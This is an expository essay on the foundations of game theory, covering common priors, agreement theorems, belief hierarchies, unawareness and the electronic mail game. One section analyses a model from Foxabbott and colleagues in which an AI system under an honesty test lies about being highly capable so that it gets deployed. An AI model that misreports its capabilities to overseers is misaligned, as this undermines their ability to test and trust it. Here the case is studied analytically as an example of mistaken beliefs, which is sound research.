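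Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard account of individual choice under uncertainty, derives both separately for each person. Two people can value a holiday differently without having different information about it, so a defender of common priors has to explain why probabilities are different. One difference is that probabilities are about the world and can be wrong, but two people can still reasonably hold different ones before the evidence comes in.

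A theorem that Aumann published in 1976 sharpens the disagreement. Suppose two people have a common prior, and it is common knowledge between them that one puts the chance of rain at *a* and the other at *b*. Their common knowledge leaves open a range of possibilities. Whatever the first person might have observed within that range, her probability of rain is *a*, so the prior probability of rain across the range is also *a*. The same reasoning for the second person gives *b*, so *a* must equal *b*, and the two cannot "agree to disagree". Apparently reasonable people openly disagree all the time, so critics take the theorem as evidence against the assumption of a common prior. A defender can answer that people rarely have real common knowledge of each other's probabilities, or that they are less rational than they appear.

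Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the common prior assumption may not make sense. Aumann had relied on it to argue that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept equilibrium as a consequence. Gul considers two readings of the model. If a type only encodes a player's current hierarchy of beliefs, then the stage before chance assigned the types never happened, and it is meaningless to say what the players believed then. If the stage did happen, the prior describes the players' real earlier beliefs, but Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and finds the common prior problematic there too.

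Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer the first half of this objection by restating local versions of the assumption in terms of the players' actual beliefs, with no earlier stage. The comparison of odds above is a simple test of this kind, since it also uses only the players' current beliefs. So we can say what a common prior means for people who never had one. But this only gives a condition that their beliefs would have to meet, and Aumann's reason for expecting them to meet it appealed to a time before the players had different information.

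Hanson tries to supply a better reason by asking where priors come from. Suppose a coin toss at your birth set your initial estimate of the chance that a stranger is a cheat. It landed heads, which gave you 10 per cent, but tails would have given you 50 per cent. If you accept that the toss had nothing to do with strangers' honesty, it is hard to justify keeping the 10 per cent just because the coin landed heads. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay about the argument, judges it "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. The argument requires an agent to treat the facts of its own creation like evidence it has learned, and people can also disagree about those facts.

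Much of this may not matter for a player who looks at only finitely many layers. In *Approximately Common Priors*, Lipman (1995) considers finite models in which the players' priors rule out the same states. He proves that for any such model and any number *N*, there is a model with a common prior that has the same beliefs at every layer up to *N*. The bettors above satisfy his condition, so some common-prior model matches their beliefs for the first million layers, though it may need far more than four types.

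Different priors can still cause harm at the second layer. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an online post about AI agents from different developers, argues that we can't expect such agents to have the same priors or to know each other's. In its example, a threatener demands something worth 2 to the target and threatens damage worth 10 if the target refuses. He may have committed himself to carrying out the threat. Suppose that uncommitted threateners would say the same thing, so the threat doesn't change the target's estimate of the chance that he is committed. The target should give in if it thinks that chance is above 0.2, and a committed threatener will make the threat only if he expects the target to give in.

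If both sides use the same probability, and the threatener knows it, he never has to carry out a threat. Above 0.2 the target gives in, and below 0.2 the threatener makes no threat. But if the target's probability is 0.1 and the threatener believes it is 0.3, he makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out, which is the worst result for both. The post suggests that developers could agree beforehand on a method for calculating a shared probability from data both agents can see. Asking the agents to report their probabilities would not be enough, because a target would gain by understating its own.

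### An AI system that misunderstands its test

Foxabbott and colleagues drop the common prior. They use influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each chance event, decision and payoff, and arrows showing what affects what and who observes what. In the usual version for several agents, everyone knows the graph, but in theirs each agent has beliefs about which graph is correct and what the others believe. They prove that their model is equivalent to an ordinary game tree with incomplete information and no common prior.

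In the example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9, and the system reports either high or low. The human can see the true capability and is testing the system's honesty. She gains 1 if she deploys a system that told the truth, loses 5 if she deploys one that lied, and gets 0 if she deploys nothing. The system gains 1 if she deploys it and loses 1 if she doesn't.

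The system has misunderstood the test and is certain that she can't see its capability. It is also certain that she is trying to screen out dangerous systems, so she would gain 1 from deploying a low-capability system and lose 5 from deploying a high-capability one, and that all this is common knowledge.

Let *p* be a common prior over the true situation and the imagined one. A prior must equal the average of the beliefs that follow from it, so:

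In both situations, the system gives the true situation probability 0.

Hence *p*(true) = 0 × *p*(true) + 0 × *p*(imagined) = 0.

But the human is certain of the true situation, and updating can't raise a probability from 0 to 1. No common prior fits.

This depends on the system being completely certain. Suppose it gives the true situation a small probability *ε*, and the human knows which test she is running. Then only the human has more than one type, and the system's own belief can serve as the common prior, as in the exception above. If the imagined human deploys only after a low report, a highly capable system expects a payoff of 1 − 2*ε* from reporting low capability and 2*ε* − 1 from telling the truth. So whenever *ε* is below one-half, the Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which the system always reports low capability. A model with a common prior can therefore describe a badly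 mistaken agent, provided the agent gives the truth some probability. But the true situation has a low prior probability in this model only because the system thinks it is unlikely.

### Why Nash equilibrium is a poor guide here

If the system is completely certain, Foxabbott and colleagues can still prove that the game has an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium, but it has too many of them. A strategy has to specify what the human would do in the imagined situation as well as the true one. She is certain that the imagined situation isn't real, so her plan for it doesn't affect her expected payoff, and any plan for it is a best response. In the equilibrium that Foxabbott and colleagues describe, she would decide at random in the imagined situation.

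The system takes the imagined situation to be real, so in this equilibrium it expects a random decision and no report is better than any other. It always reports low capability, but telling the truth would satisfy the definition equally well, so the definition doesn't predict which report it will make.

The system also has no reason to expect a random decision. If it always reports low capability, a human in the imagined situation learns nothing from the report. Her expected value from deploying the system is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so she should always deploy it. In the equilibrium, then, the system expects irrational behaviour from someone it believes to be rational. This is what Foxabbott and colleagues mean when they say Nash equilibrium violates common knowledge of rationality.

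Selten's version of Harsanyi's game repairs this without giving up equilibrium. It treats each type as a separate player, so the imagined human also has to choose a best response, and random decisions are no longer acceptable. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that the equivalent game trees have such an equilibrium when everything is finite and players remember what they have seen. They set this equilibrium aside because they associate it with a stage before types are fixed, which their diagrams don't represent.

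### Solving from the bottom up

For agents with a finite depth of reasoning, Foxabbott and colleagues propose an alternative called a recursive best response solution. At the bottom layer of beliefs, everyone's behaviour is fixed except one agent's, so that agent faces an ordinary decision and can choose whatever maximises its expected payoff. The next agent up treats that choice as fixed and does the same, and so on to the top. Planning models that nest agents inside each other use a similar recursion.

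In the example, suppose the system believes that the human expects truthful reports. In the imagined test, a human who expected this would deploy exactly when the system reports low capability, so the system's best response is always to report low capability. The real human foresees this, looks at the true capability, and deploys only if the report is true. A system with low capability therefore passes, and one with high capability lies and fails.

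The system expects a payoff of 1 but averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it had always told the truth, it would have received 1, and the human would have averaged 1 instead of 0.9. The misunderstanding leaves both worse off, although each chose correctly given what it believed.

This is a much more plausible prediction than a random decision, but it depends on the assumption made at the bottom layer. If the system instead believes that the human expects a meaningless report, unrelated to capability, then in the imagined test she would ignore the report and always deploy, because deploying is worth 0.4 on average. The system would have no reason to prefer one report to another, and the solution would change. Foxabbott and colleagues say that their method guarantees common knowledge of rationality, but in their own worked example they suggest that the system may expect the human not to model it as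 maximising anything. Every agent above the bottom layer is rational, but someone has to specify the behaviour at the bottom.

They also need an assumption they call open-mindedness: for any observation an agent might face, the agent must give positive probability to some model in which that observation could occur. Otherwise the agent could see something that none of its models allows, and the method would give it no best response.

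### Representing beliefs and computing with them

Mertens and Zamir's theorem resembles the theorem that every point on a line has a decimal expansion, although nobody can write out the expansion in full for most points. With only two possible facts, a first-layer belief is a number between 0 and 1, and a second-layer belief is a distribution over pairs of such a number and a fact. Even in this case, no finite list of numbers can generally specify the second-layer belief, and a third-layer belief is a distribution over distributions of this kind.

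An agent can avoid this by using a small model. The two-by-two table specifies infinitely many layers of belief with three free numbers, and the system's misunderstanding can be modelled with only two situations that refer to each other. Any computer could store either model. But the models are small because someone has already excluded every other type, and the existence proofs don't show which types to exclude. Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show the players how to find it, or which one to expect if there are several.

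In the example, the human has the right model because Foxabbott and colleagues gave it to her. The system also has a type, with coherent beliefs at every layer, and it works out its best response without error. One time in ten, it has high capability, reports low capability, and is certain that the human will deploy it, but she rejects it.

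## Impossibility proofs: self-reference and unforeseen possibilities

The universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities about a fixed list of facts. A player's beliefs can still fall outside this space if they are not ordinary probabilities, or if the list leaves something out. Theorists have proved that no single model can contain every belief of certain other kinds, and that the usual models can't represent someone who has never thought of some possibility.

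### A belief that no model contains

Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, start from this sentence about two players:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

"Assumes" is a technical term here. A player's assumption is its strongest belief about the other player, the one that implies all its other beliefs about that player. If you believe that the stranger is a cheat with a forged reference, and nothing further about him, that is your assumption. You also believe that he is a cheat, but you don't assume it, because you believe something stronger.

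Suppose Ann thinks Bob's assumption is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes about her is true, so in her view his assumption is right, and she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes about her is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong, and she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have these beliefs.

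The formal proof does not use the word "wrong", so it does not rely on a verbal trick like that of the liar who says he is lying. A belief model lists the possible states of each player and records, for each state, which of the other player's states it considers possible. Brandenburger and Keisler call this "seeing", and every state sees at least one state of the other player. Let *D* be the set of Ann's states that are not seen by any of the states they see. Suppose that in state *x* Ann believes that Bob assumes *D*. This means that every state of Bob's that *x* sees in turn sees all the states in *D* and no others.

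- If *x* is in *D*, take any state *y* that *x* sees. It sees everything in *D*, including *x*. But *x* is in *D*, so no state that *x* sees can see it back.
- If *x* is not in *D*, then some state *y* that *x* sees does see *x* back. But *y* sees only states in *D*, so *x* is in *D*.

Both cases are contradictory, so no model contains such a state.

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete if, for every statement about one player that is true in some state, the other player has a state in which they assume it. If every set of states counted as a statement, counting would rule out complete models. If Bob had three states, they would form seven non-empty sets, so Ann would need at least seven states, one for each assumption. Bob would then need at least 127, and so on. Infinite models have the same problem, because an infinite set also has more subsets than members.

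Players can't put most of those sets into words, but the theorem also applies to statements in the model's own first-order language, which combines "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" with the record of who considers what possible. Every model lacks an assumption that this language can express. The proof shows that a missing assumption must be a trivial truth, *D*, "Bob assumes *D*", or one of three ordinary statements: that Bob rules out nothing, that Ann believes this, or that Bob believes she believes it.

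Relaxing any one of several requirements makes complete models possible. For example, one can ask for a player who believes each statement instead of one who assumes it. One can also require only that Ann be able to assume everything about Bob, and not the reverse, so the difficulty arises only when both players model each other. A third option is to give the players a language without "not". They can then express that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her state possible, but not the negation of this, which is *D*. Brandenburger and Keisler think the existence proofs for universal type spaces succeed in the same way, because they put mathematical conditions on the model that limit what a player's beliefs can single out.

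These restrictions matter to theorists because some arguments require complete models. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two such arguments, both of which can justify the backward reasoning that implies the chain store never fights. Both work only by restricting the language in which players form beliefs. The missing beliefs probably matter little to someone deciding whether to trust a stranger, since few people have precise and complete beliefs about a stranger's precise and complete beliefs about them. But a theorist can't guarantee that a model, however rich, includes everything its players could put into words.

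Theorists also tend to assume, without saying so, that the players are certain of the model itself. Fukuda (2020) states this assumption formally in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model Itself*.

### Why probabilities escape where knowledge does not

Economists often describe information without probabilities, using knowledge spaces. In a knowledge space, each player can tell some states of the world apart, and it knows whatever is true in all the states it can't distinguish from the actual one. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, prove that with at least two players and two possible facts, there is no universal knowledge space into which all the others fit.

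To see why probabilities behave differently, imagine a machine that counts upwards and may stop at any number. One listener knows that it will stop eventually, and another thinks it might run for ever. If you ask them whether they know that it will stop by step 10, step 1,000 or any other finite step, both will always say no, so you can't tell from their answers which of them knows that it will stop eventually.

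If both listeners give probabilities, their answers about finite steps are enough to tell them apart. The first listener's probability that the machine stops by step *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows. If the second listener gives a probability of 0.1 to the machine never stopping, her probability that it stops by step *n* can't rise above 0.9.

The same thing happens with layers of belief, so the universal type space needs no layer beyond the finite ones. But with layers of knowledge, all the finite layers together can leave some questions open. The answer to each question is a new fact that the players may or may not know, so another series of layers begins.

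Heifetz and Samet construct an example with a coin toss and two players who are sober at some stages and drunk at others. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed. One who is sober at stage 1 knows whether the other player was sober at stage 0, and so on. Each player eventually gets drunk and stays drunk for all the remaining finite stages. Nothing a player learns at the finite stages reveals whether the other's final drunk period began at an even or an odd stage. A player who is sober at the first stage after all the finite ones does know this. Later stages concern who was sober at that one, and the construction can continue past any point. A space with more layers never fits into one with fewer, so no space can hold them all. Heifetz and Samet (1999) call the result an "unbounded stairway" in *Hierarchies of knowledge*.

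*Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (Meier, 2006) supports this explanation. It studies probabilities that need not be continuous, meaning that they add up over finitely many disjoint events but may not over infinitely many. Whether a universal space exists then depends on which events must have a probability. If every set of states must have one, there is no universal space.

The result about knowledge also depends on what a universal space has to contain. Roy and Pacuit note that universal structures do exist relative to a language with only finite sentences. Heifetz and Samet's theorem therefore has little practical effect on agents who can think only finite thoughts. Fukuda (2025), in *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space*, constructs a universal space for non-probabilistic beliefs, including knowledge, so he must be placing different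 conditions on the spaces than Heifetz and Samet do. A universal space can also be incomplete, as Pintér (2013) shows in *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space* for the space that combines knowledge and probability.

### Reasoning that reaches no decision

Suppose a model does contain everything relevant. A player who follows the regress all the way may still not learn what to do. Two friends who can't contact each other must choose between two cafés. Ann prefers the first and Bob the second, but both care most about meeting:

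| | Bob goes to the first | Bob goes to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the first | Ann 2, Bob 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to the second | 0, 0 | Ann 1, Bob 2 |

If neither can choose at random, the game has two equilibria, one at each café. Theorists call a game's equilibria interchangeable if combining one player's part of any equilibrium with the other player's part of any other gives an equilibrium. These two aren't interchangeable, because if Ann follows one and Bob the other, they miss each other.

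*Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation* (Hu and Kaneko, 2014) treats a player's reasoning as formal proof. The player starts from the payoffs and a rule for making decisions and predictions, believes that the other player starts from the same things, believes that the other believes this, and so on indefinitely. If the equilibria are interchangeable, the player can prove for each action either that it is a possible decision or that it isn't. In the café game, Ann can prove neither of these about either café. Roughly, her beliefs are compatible with both friends settling on the first café and with both settling on the second, so no valid argument from those beliefs can rule out either.

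This is different from having no equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. If the players can't choose randomly, no pair of actions is an equilibrium, and a player can prove that neither heads nor tails is a possible decision. She then knows that her rule has failed and can look for another one. Hu and Kaneko point out that in the café game she may not even be able to notice that the question is undecidable.

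Hu and Kaneko's result has the same form as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. But they attribute it mainly to two people reasoning separately about payoffs that depend on both of them. People manage to meet in cafés by using habits or hints that aren't part of the payoffs. The game with the stranger's message also has equilibria that aren't interchangeable: in one you sometimes trust a message, and in the other nobody sends any. Hu and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover this game, because the game involves random choices and private information, but you likewise can't work out from the payoffs and probabilities which equilibrium the stranger has in mind.

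### Deciding how to decide

A single agent can face a regress too. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the stranger is a cheat, so that trusting him is worth 1.5 on average. Working this out takes time and effort, so you have to decide whether to do it or follow a rule of thumb. Finding the best answer to that question takes more time and effort, so the same choice arises again. If solving each level of the problem reduces your payoff by 0.2, eight levels take away more than the deal is worth. If the reduction halves at each level, all the levels together take away only 0.4, but there is no general reason why it should halve.

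Mongin and Walliser (1988) treat this problem abstractly in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. It is most awkward for the view that a rational agent always chooses the best option, since an agent who must also find the best way of choosing never finishes deciding. Mongin (2000) concludes in *Does optimization imply rationality* that the regress is a significant argument that an agent can optimise without being rational.

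Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, defends the weaker claim that a theorist can consistently assume that an agent with limited reasoning ability optimises, though the agent's choice may be far from the best one in fact. Economists often assume that such agents choose the best decision procedure available. This seems inconsistent, because someone who can't find the best action presumably can't find the best procedure either, and adding a procedure for choosing procedures only moves the problem. Lipman shows that the regress closes if one continues it transfinitely (past all the finite levels) and describes the options as the agent perceives them. The resulting set contains every option the agent perceives, including every way of refining its own perceptions. No choice of procedure is left outside the set, so the agent takes the option it perceives as best.

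Under stronger conditions, the regress closes without going past the finite levels. In *Universal Choice Spaces and Expected Utility*, Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) consider an agent who is unsure of its own preferences, has to choose among possible ones, is unsure how to rank those, and so on. They require the outcomes to form a compact space, which roughly means that finitely many outcomes can approximate all the others as closely as you like. They also require each level to shrink differences by a fixed factor, so remote levels matter less and less. Every decision procedure is then a finite list of probability distributions. But the shrinkage comes from how they scale distances and utilities, so their theorem doesn't show that real deliberation has this property.

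In daily life, people stop after a level or two of deciding how to decide. Lin (2014) asks what would make stopping there rational. Lipman's theorem doesn't settle this, because an agent with little time can't survey a transfinite set of options to find the one it perceives as best.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In all these models, the players can consider every possibility on the modeller's list. Suppose you have thought carefully about whether the stranger is honest or a cheat, but it has never occurred to you that he doesn't care about the deal and is keeping you at the front door while an accomplice goes in at the back.

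If you never thought of the accomplice, you gave that possibility no probability, not even zero. Assigning a probability requires considering the possibility, and then you are no longer unaware of it. If a neighbour asks "Did you lock the back door?", the question can change your behaviour by making you think of an accomplice, even though it gives you no evidence about the stranger. If you had already considered the accomplice and assigned probability zero, the question would change nothing.

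The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between a player who rules out an opponent's action and one who never conceives of it. A model that gives the action probability zero describes both players identically. They might still differ in what they know about their own knowledge. Someone who has considered the accomplice and is unsure whether he exists knows that she doesn't know, while someone who has never thought of him doesn't know even that. So perhaps being unaware of *E* just means not knowing *E*, not knowing that you don't know it, and so on.

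Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini showed a problem with this definition, using a variant of the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that didn't bark. If a person breaks in, the dog barks. If another dog gets in, the cat howls. If nobody does, the night is silent. Watson understands a bark or a howl, but he doesn't notice silence, so on a silent night he considers all three cases possible. By the definition, he is then unaware of a human intruder, because he doesn't know that there is one and doesn't know that he doesn't know. He is unaware of this only on silent nights. He never knows that a night is silent, and because this is true in all three cases, he knows that he never knows it. By the same definition, he is therefore aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

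Eddie Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that a better definition won't help. They proposed three conditions that any notion of unawareness should satisfy:

1. If you are unaware of *E*, you don't know *E*, and you don't know that you don't know it.
2. You never know that you are unaware of *E*.
3. If you are unaware of *E*, you are also unaware that you are unaware of it.

Suppose you are unaware of the accomplice, and call this fact *U*. By condition 3, you are unaware of *U*. By condition 1, you therefore don't know that you don't know *U*. But by condition 2, you don't know *U* in any state of the model. In standard models, a player knows whatever is true in every state, so you do know that you don't know *U*. That is a contradiction, so nobody in such a model is unaware of anything.

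One could drop the assumption that players know whatever is true in every state, while still assuming that they know the consequences of what they know. But then a player who doesn't know one of these truths, perhaps because she has never thought of the accomplice, can't know anything else, even her own name, because everything else implies that truth.

In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper published a repair that replaces the single set of states with several, some of which describe the world in a richer vocabulary than others. Each state in the richest set specifies whether the stranger is honest and whether there is an accomplice, while states in a poorer set specify only whether he is honest. The actual state is in the rich set, but all the states you consider possible are in the poor one, where "there is an accomplice" is neither true nor false. The statement "you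 don't know *U*" is now true only in states that can describe an accomplice. You consider no such state possible, so you don't know that you don't know *U*, and the contradiction disappears. You still know your own name, because the poorer vocabulary can express it.

This lets a theorist describe a cheat who knows more than you do and knows that you haven't thought of the accomplice. It doesn't help you, because only someone who has thought of the accomplice can write down the richer set of states.

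### Small worlds and large ones

Savage restricted his theory of expected utility to what he called small worlds, in which it is feasible to "look before you leap". In his 1954 book he contrasts this proverb with "cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving some things until later. To look before you leap in everything, you would have to consider every possible course of events in advance and choose one plan for your whole life, which he regarded as an absurd ideal.

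The economist Ken Binmore builds on this restriction. The main argument for Savage's axioms is that they keep your choices consistent. Binmore asks how anyone becomes consistent. You would have to imagine each piece of evidence that could arrive, ask yourself what you would then believe, and adjust your answers until they are consistent. You can finish this work only in a small world, where your prior probabilities summarise the result. In a large world, evidence may arrive that you never imagined, so Binmore concludes that Bayesian methods have no special authority there.

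Suppose the stranger asks whether your house has a back door. If your list contains only honest strangers and cheats, you can still update by considering which of them is more likely to ask that. But it would be wiser to consider why anyone would want to know, and to extend the list. You can't get a new possibility from Bayes's rule, which only divides probability among the ones you already have.

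A defender of Savage can reply that every useful description is coarse. "He is a cheat" covers many ways of cheating without listing them all. The reply works if you would lose about the same amount from each, or if you know the average loss. But neither description on your list covers the accomplice, and the loss he causes is unrelated to the terms of the deal.

### The catch-all state

One apparent fix is to add a state called "something else" and give it a probability. If four in every hundred of your past dealings with strangers went in a way you hadn't thought of, 0.04 seems reasonable. Dividing the remaining 0.96 as before, with three honest strangers to every cheat, gives 0.72 for honest and 0.24 for a cheat.

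To compare trusting with refusing, you also need a payoff. Let *x* be how much better off you are if you trust than if you refuse, on average, when the truth is something else. The advantage of trusting is then

0.72 × 4 − 0.24 × 6 + 0.04*x* = 1.44 + 0.04*x*,

which is positive exactly when *x* is above −36. But what is *x*? If the unforeseen possibility is an accomplice at the back door, you lose your belongings whatever you tell the stranger, so *x* may be close to 0. If the deal gives the stranger a way to empty your bank account, *x* could be −500. You can't settle the matter by thinking about the content of the state, since by definition you don't know its content. Making the state less likely doesn't remove the problem. At a probability of 0.004, you should trust if *x* is above about −374, and you know no better whether that is so.

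You could also estimate *x* by averaging the losses from past surprises. This may work fairly well if nobody is choosing the surprises and none is vastly worse than the others. Insurers do something similar when they hold reserves against kinds of losses they haven't listed. But a deceiver who knows your list can choose a surprise because it is damaging to you, and then the average of earlier surprises is a poor guide. Some of those earlier surprises are also on your list now, so they no longer belong to "something else".

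The catch-all state also lacks a likelihood for new evidence. When the stranger asks about the back door, you should raise the probability of "something else" if the question is more likely in that state than among honest strangers and cheats, but you can't say how likely it is without knowing what the state contains. In a game, you also need to know what the stranger would do in that state and what he would expect of you. You don't know either, so you can't work out his best response. Your own list of actions may also be too short. For example, if it includes only trusting and refusing him, it omits locking the back door.

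Sometimes you can limit *x* without knowing what the surprise would be. If you deal through a closed door and put only 30 at risk, and the stranger has no other way to harm you, *x* can't be below −30. At a probability of 0.04, you should then trust him. The limit is only as reliable as your grounds for thinking that he has no other way to harm you.

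## Sensitivity proofs: how much distant layers of belief can change a decision

Even if a player's list of possibilities is complete, the player can't think through infinitely many layers of belief. Considering only the first few is safe in games where distant layers hardly affect the best choice, but in other games a difference at the hundredth layer can reverse that choice.

### The electronic mail game

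The standard example of a game in which distant layers matter comes from Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The version here has slightly simpler payoffs. Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest in a venture, and *v* is its value:

| | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | Ann *v*, Bob *v* | Ann *v* − 3, Bob 0 |
| Ann stays out | Ann 0, Bob *v* − 3 | 0, 0 |

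The value *v* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If *v* = −1, each player does better by staying out, whatever the other does. If *v* = 1, each player gains 1 when both invest, but a player who invests alone loses 2. When it is common knowledge that *v* = 1, both investing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out.

Only Ann learns *v*. If it is 1, her computer automatically sends Bob a message, his computer confirms that the message arrived, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then choose.

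When *v* is 1, the computers send 100 messages on average, so it seems that Ann and Bob could safely invest. But if both are rational, and this is common knowledge, neither ever does:

- If *v* is −1, Ann stays out.
- If Bob receives nothing, either *v* is −1 (probability 0.5) or *v* is 1 and Ann's message got lost (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). He is 99 per cent sure that *v* is −1, so he stays out.
- Suppose Ann sends one message and gets no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that hers got lost is 0.01/0.0199 = 1/1.99, or about 0.503, and in that case Bob stays out. Even if he invests in the other case, investing gives her at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51. She stays out.
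- Suppose Bob receives one message, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, his confirmation got lost with probability 0.503, and then Ann has no confirmation and stays out. So he stays out too.

The same calculation applies after every later message. A more reliable network doesn't help, because with a loss rate of *ε* the probability that an unanswered message was lost is 1/(2 − *ε*), which is always above one-half.

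The result depends on the payoffs and the starting odds. If a lone investor lost only 0.5, Ann could invest without a confirmation, provided she expected Bob to invest once he received her message. If the chance that *v* is −1 were below about one in 400, Bob could reasonably invest without receiving a message, so the first step of the argument would fail. The result is less sensitive to how the messages are exchanged. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) finds that it still holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

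### The theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proved that the electronic mail game is not an isolated case.

Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, those that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes, for each type, every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' behaviour that fits the type's beliefs about the facts and the others' types. Each later round does the same, but allows only beliefs that give probability 1 to actions that have survived so far. If *t* lists a type for each player, *S*(*t*) is the set of combinations of actions, one for each player, that survive every round. When *v* = 1 is common knowledge, investing and staying out both survive, because each is a best response to others doing the same.

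In many games, the surviving actions are exactly those that players could choose if they were rational and commonly believed each other to be rational. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) extends this equivalence to some games with discontinuous payoffs. For the widest class it covers, the proof needs an additional axiom of set theory.

The theorem requires a richness condition: for every player *i* and action *aᵢ*, some possible fact *θ* makes that action strictly best whatever the others do. In symbols,

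*uᵢ*(*θ*, *aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) > *uᵢ*(*θ*, *a*′*ᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) for every other action *a*′*ᵢ* and every *a₋ᵢ*.

Then for every *t* from a finite model and every *a* in *S*(*t*), there is a sequence *t*¹, *t*², *t*³, … such that

*tᵐ* → *t*, and *S*(*tᵐ*) = {*a*} for every *m*.

The arrow means that, at each layer, the beliefs in *tᵐ* get as close as you like to those in *t* as *m* grows. So you can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one by changing the first million layers by a tiny amount and the later ones as much as necessary.

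The investment game shows how the proof works. Suppose *v* could also be 4, in which case investing is best whatever the other does.

- A Bob who is sure that *v* is 4 will invest.
- An Ann who is sure that *v* is 1, and sure that she is facing that Bob, will therefore invest.
- A Bob who is sure that *v* is 1, and sure that he is facing that Ann, will invest too.

This last Bob is sure that *v* is 1 and sure that Ann is sure of it, just as he would be under common knowledge. His beliefs differ only at the third layer, where he is sure that Ann thinks he believes *v* is 4. Each further step moves the difference one layer up. If the chain starts with someone who is sure that *v* is −1, everyone in it stays out.

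The players in this chain have no common prior, but Weinstein and Yildiz show that requiring one doesn't remove the sensitivity. They use Lipman's result that models with a common prior can match any finite number of layers of belief.

### A modeller who knows the first few layers

Suppose an economist has measured the first twenty layers of Ann's and Bob's beliefs almost perfectly, and her measurements fit common knowledge that *v* is 1. Her rule selects the equilibrium in which both players gain most, so she predicts that they will invest. But her measurements also fit types for whom staying out is the only rationalizable action, and her rule would have to select staying out for those types. She would have the same problem if she predicted that they would stay out, because her measurements also fit types for whom investing is the only rationalizable action.

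According to Weinstein and Yildiz, a prediction is safe from this problem only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, in which case the analyst didn't need a rule for choosing among those strategies. Their later paper, *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, extends the argument to infinitely repeated games. For any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure on its own, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

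The theorem also implies that types with exactly one rationalizable action lie arbitrarily close to every other type. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this doesn't show that types with several rationalizable actions are rare, because closeness in this sense doesn't measure how often types occur. A fuller description of the players would probably determine what they do, but the economist can't know in advance what that will be.

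### Does the theorem ask too much?

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, says that the richness condition essentially removes all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. Suppose it is common knowledge that *v* can't exceed 3. Then staying out is always a best response to someone who stays out, and no change in distant layers can make investing the only rationalizable action.

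This defence relies on common knowledge of the limit itself. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) proves a partial version of the theorem for games played in stages, without assuming that the original model is rich. It is enough that a player thinks her opponents consider a wider range of payoffs, or thinks that they believe this about their own opponents.

One can also question the theorem's notion of closeness. Suppose the two possible values in the electronic mail game are 4 and 1, and Ann's computer still sends a message only if the value is 1. If each message has a 60 per cent chance of being lost and Ann gets no confirmation, she assigns probability 1/1.4, or about 0.71, to Bob having received nothing. In that case Bob thinks *v* is probably 4 and invests, so Ann's expected payoff from investing is at least 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 2, or about 0.14. The same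 reasoning applies at each later step, so everyone invests after any number of messages. With a 1 per cent loss rate, the argument fails at Ann's first step.

On such a bad network, ten messages in a row arrive only about once in 10,000 exchanges. Weinstein and Yildiz treat players who have reached that point as close to common knowledge because their beliefs are similar to those under common knowledge, no matter how unlikely they were to form them. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead require the prior probabilities to be similar. By their standard, a nearby model can select staying out in this game, but no nearby model can select investing.

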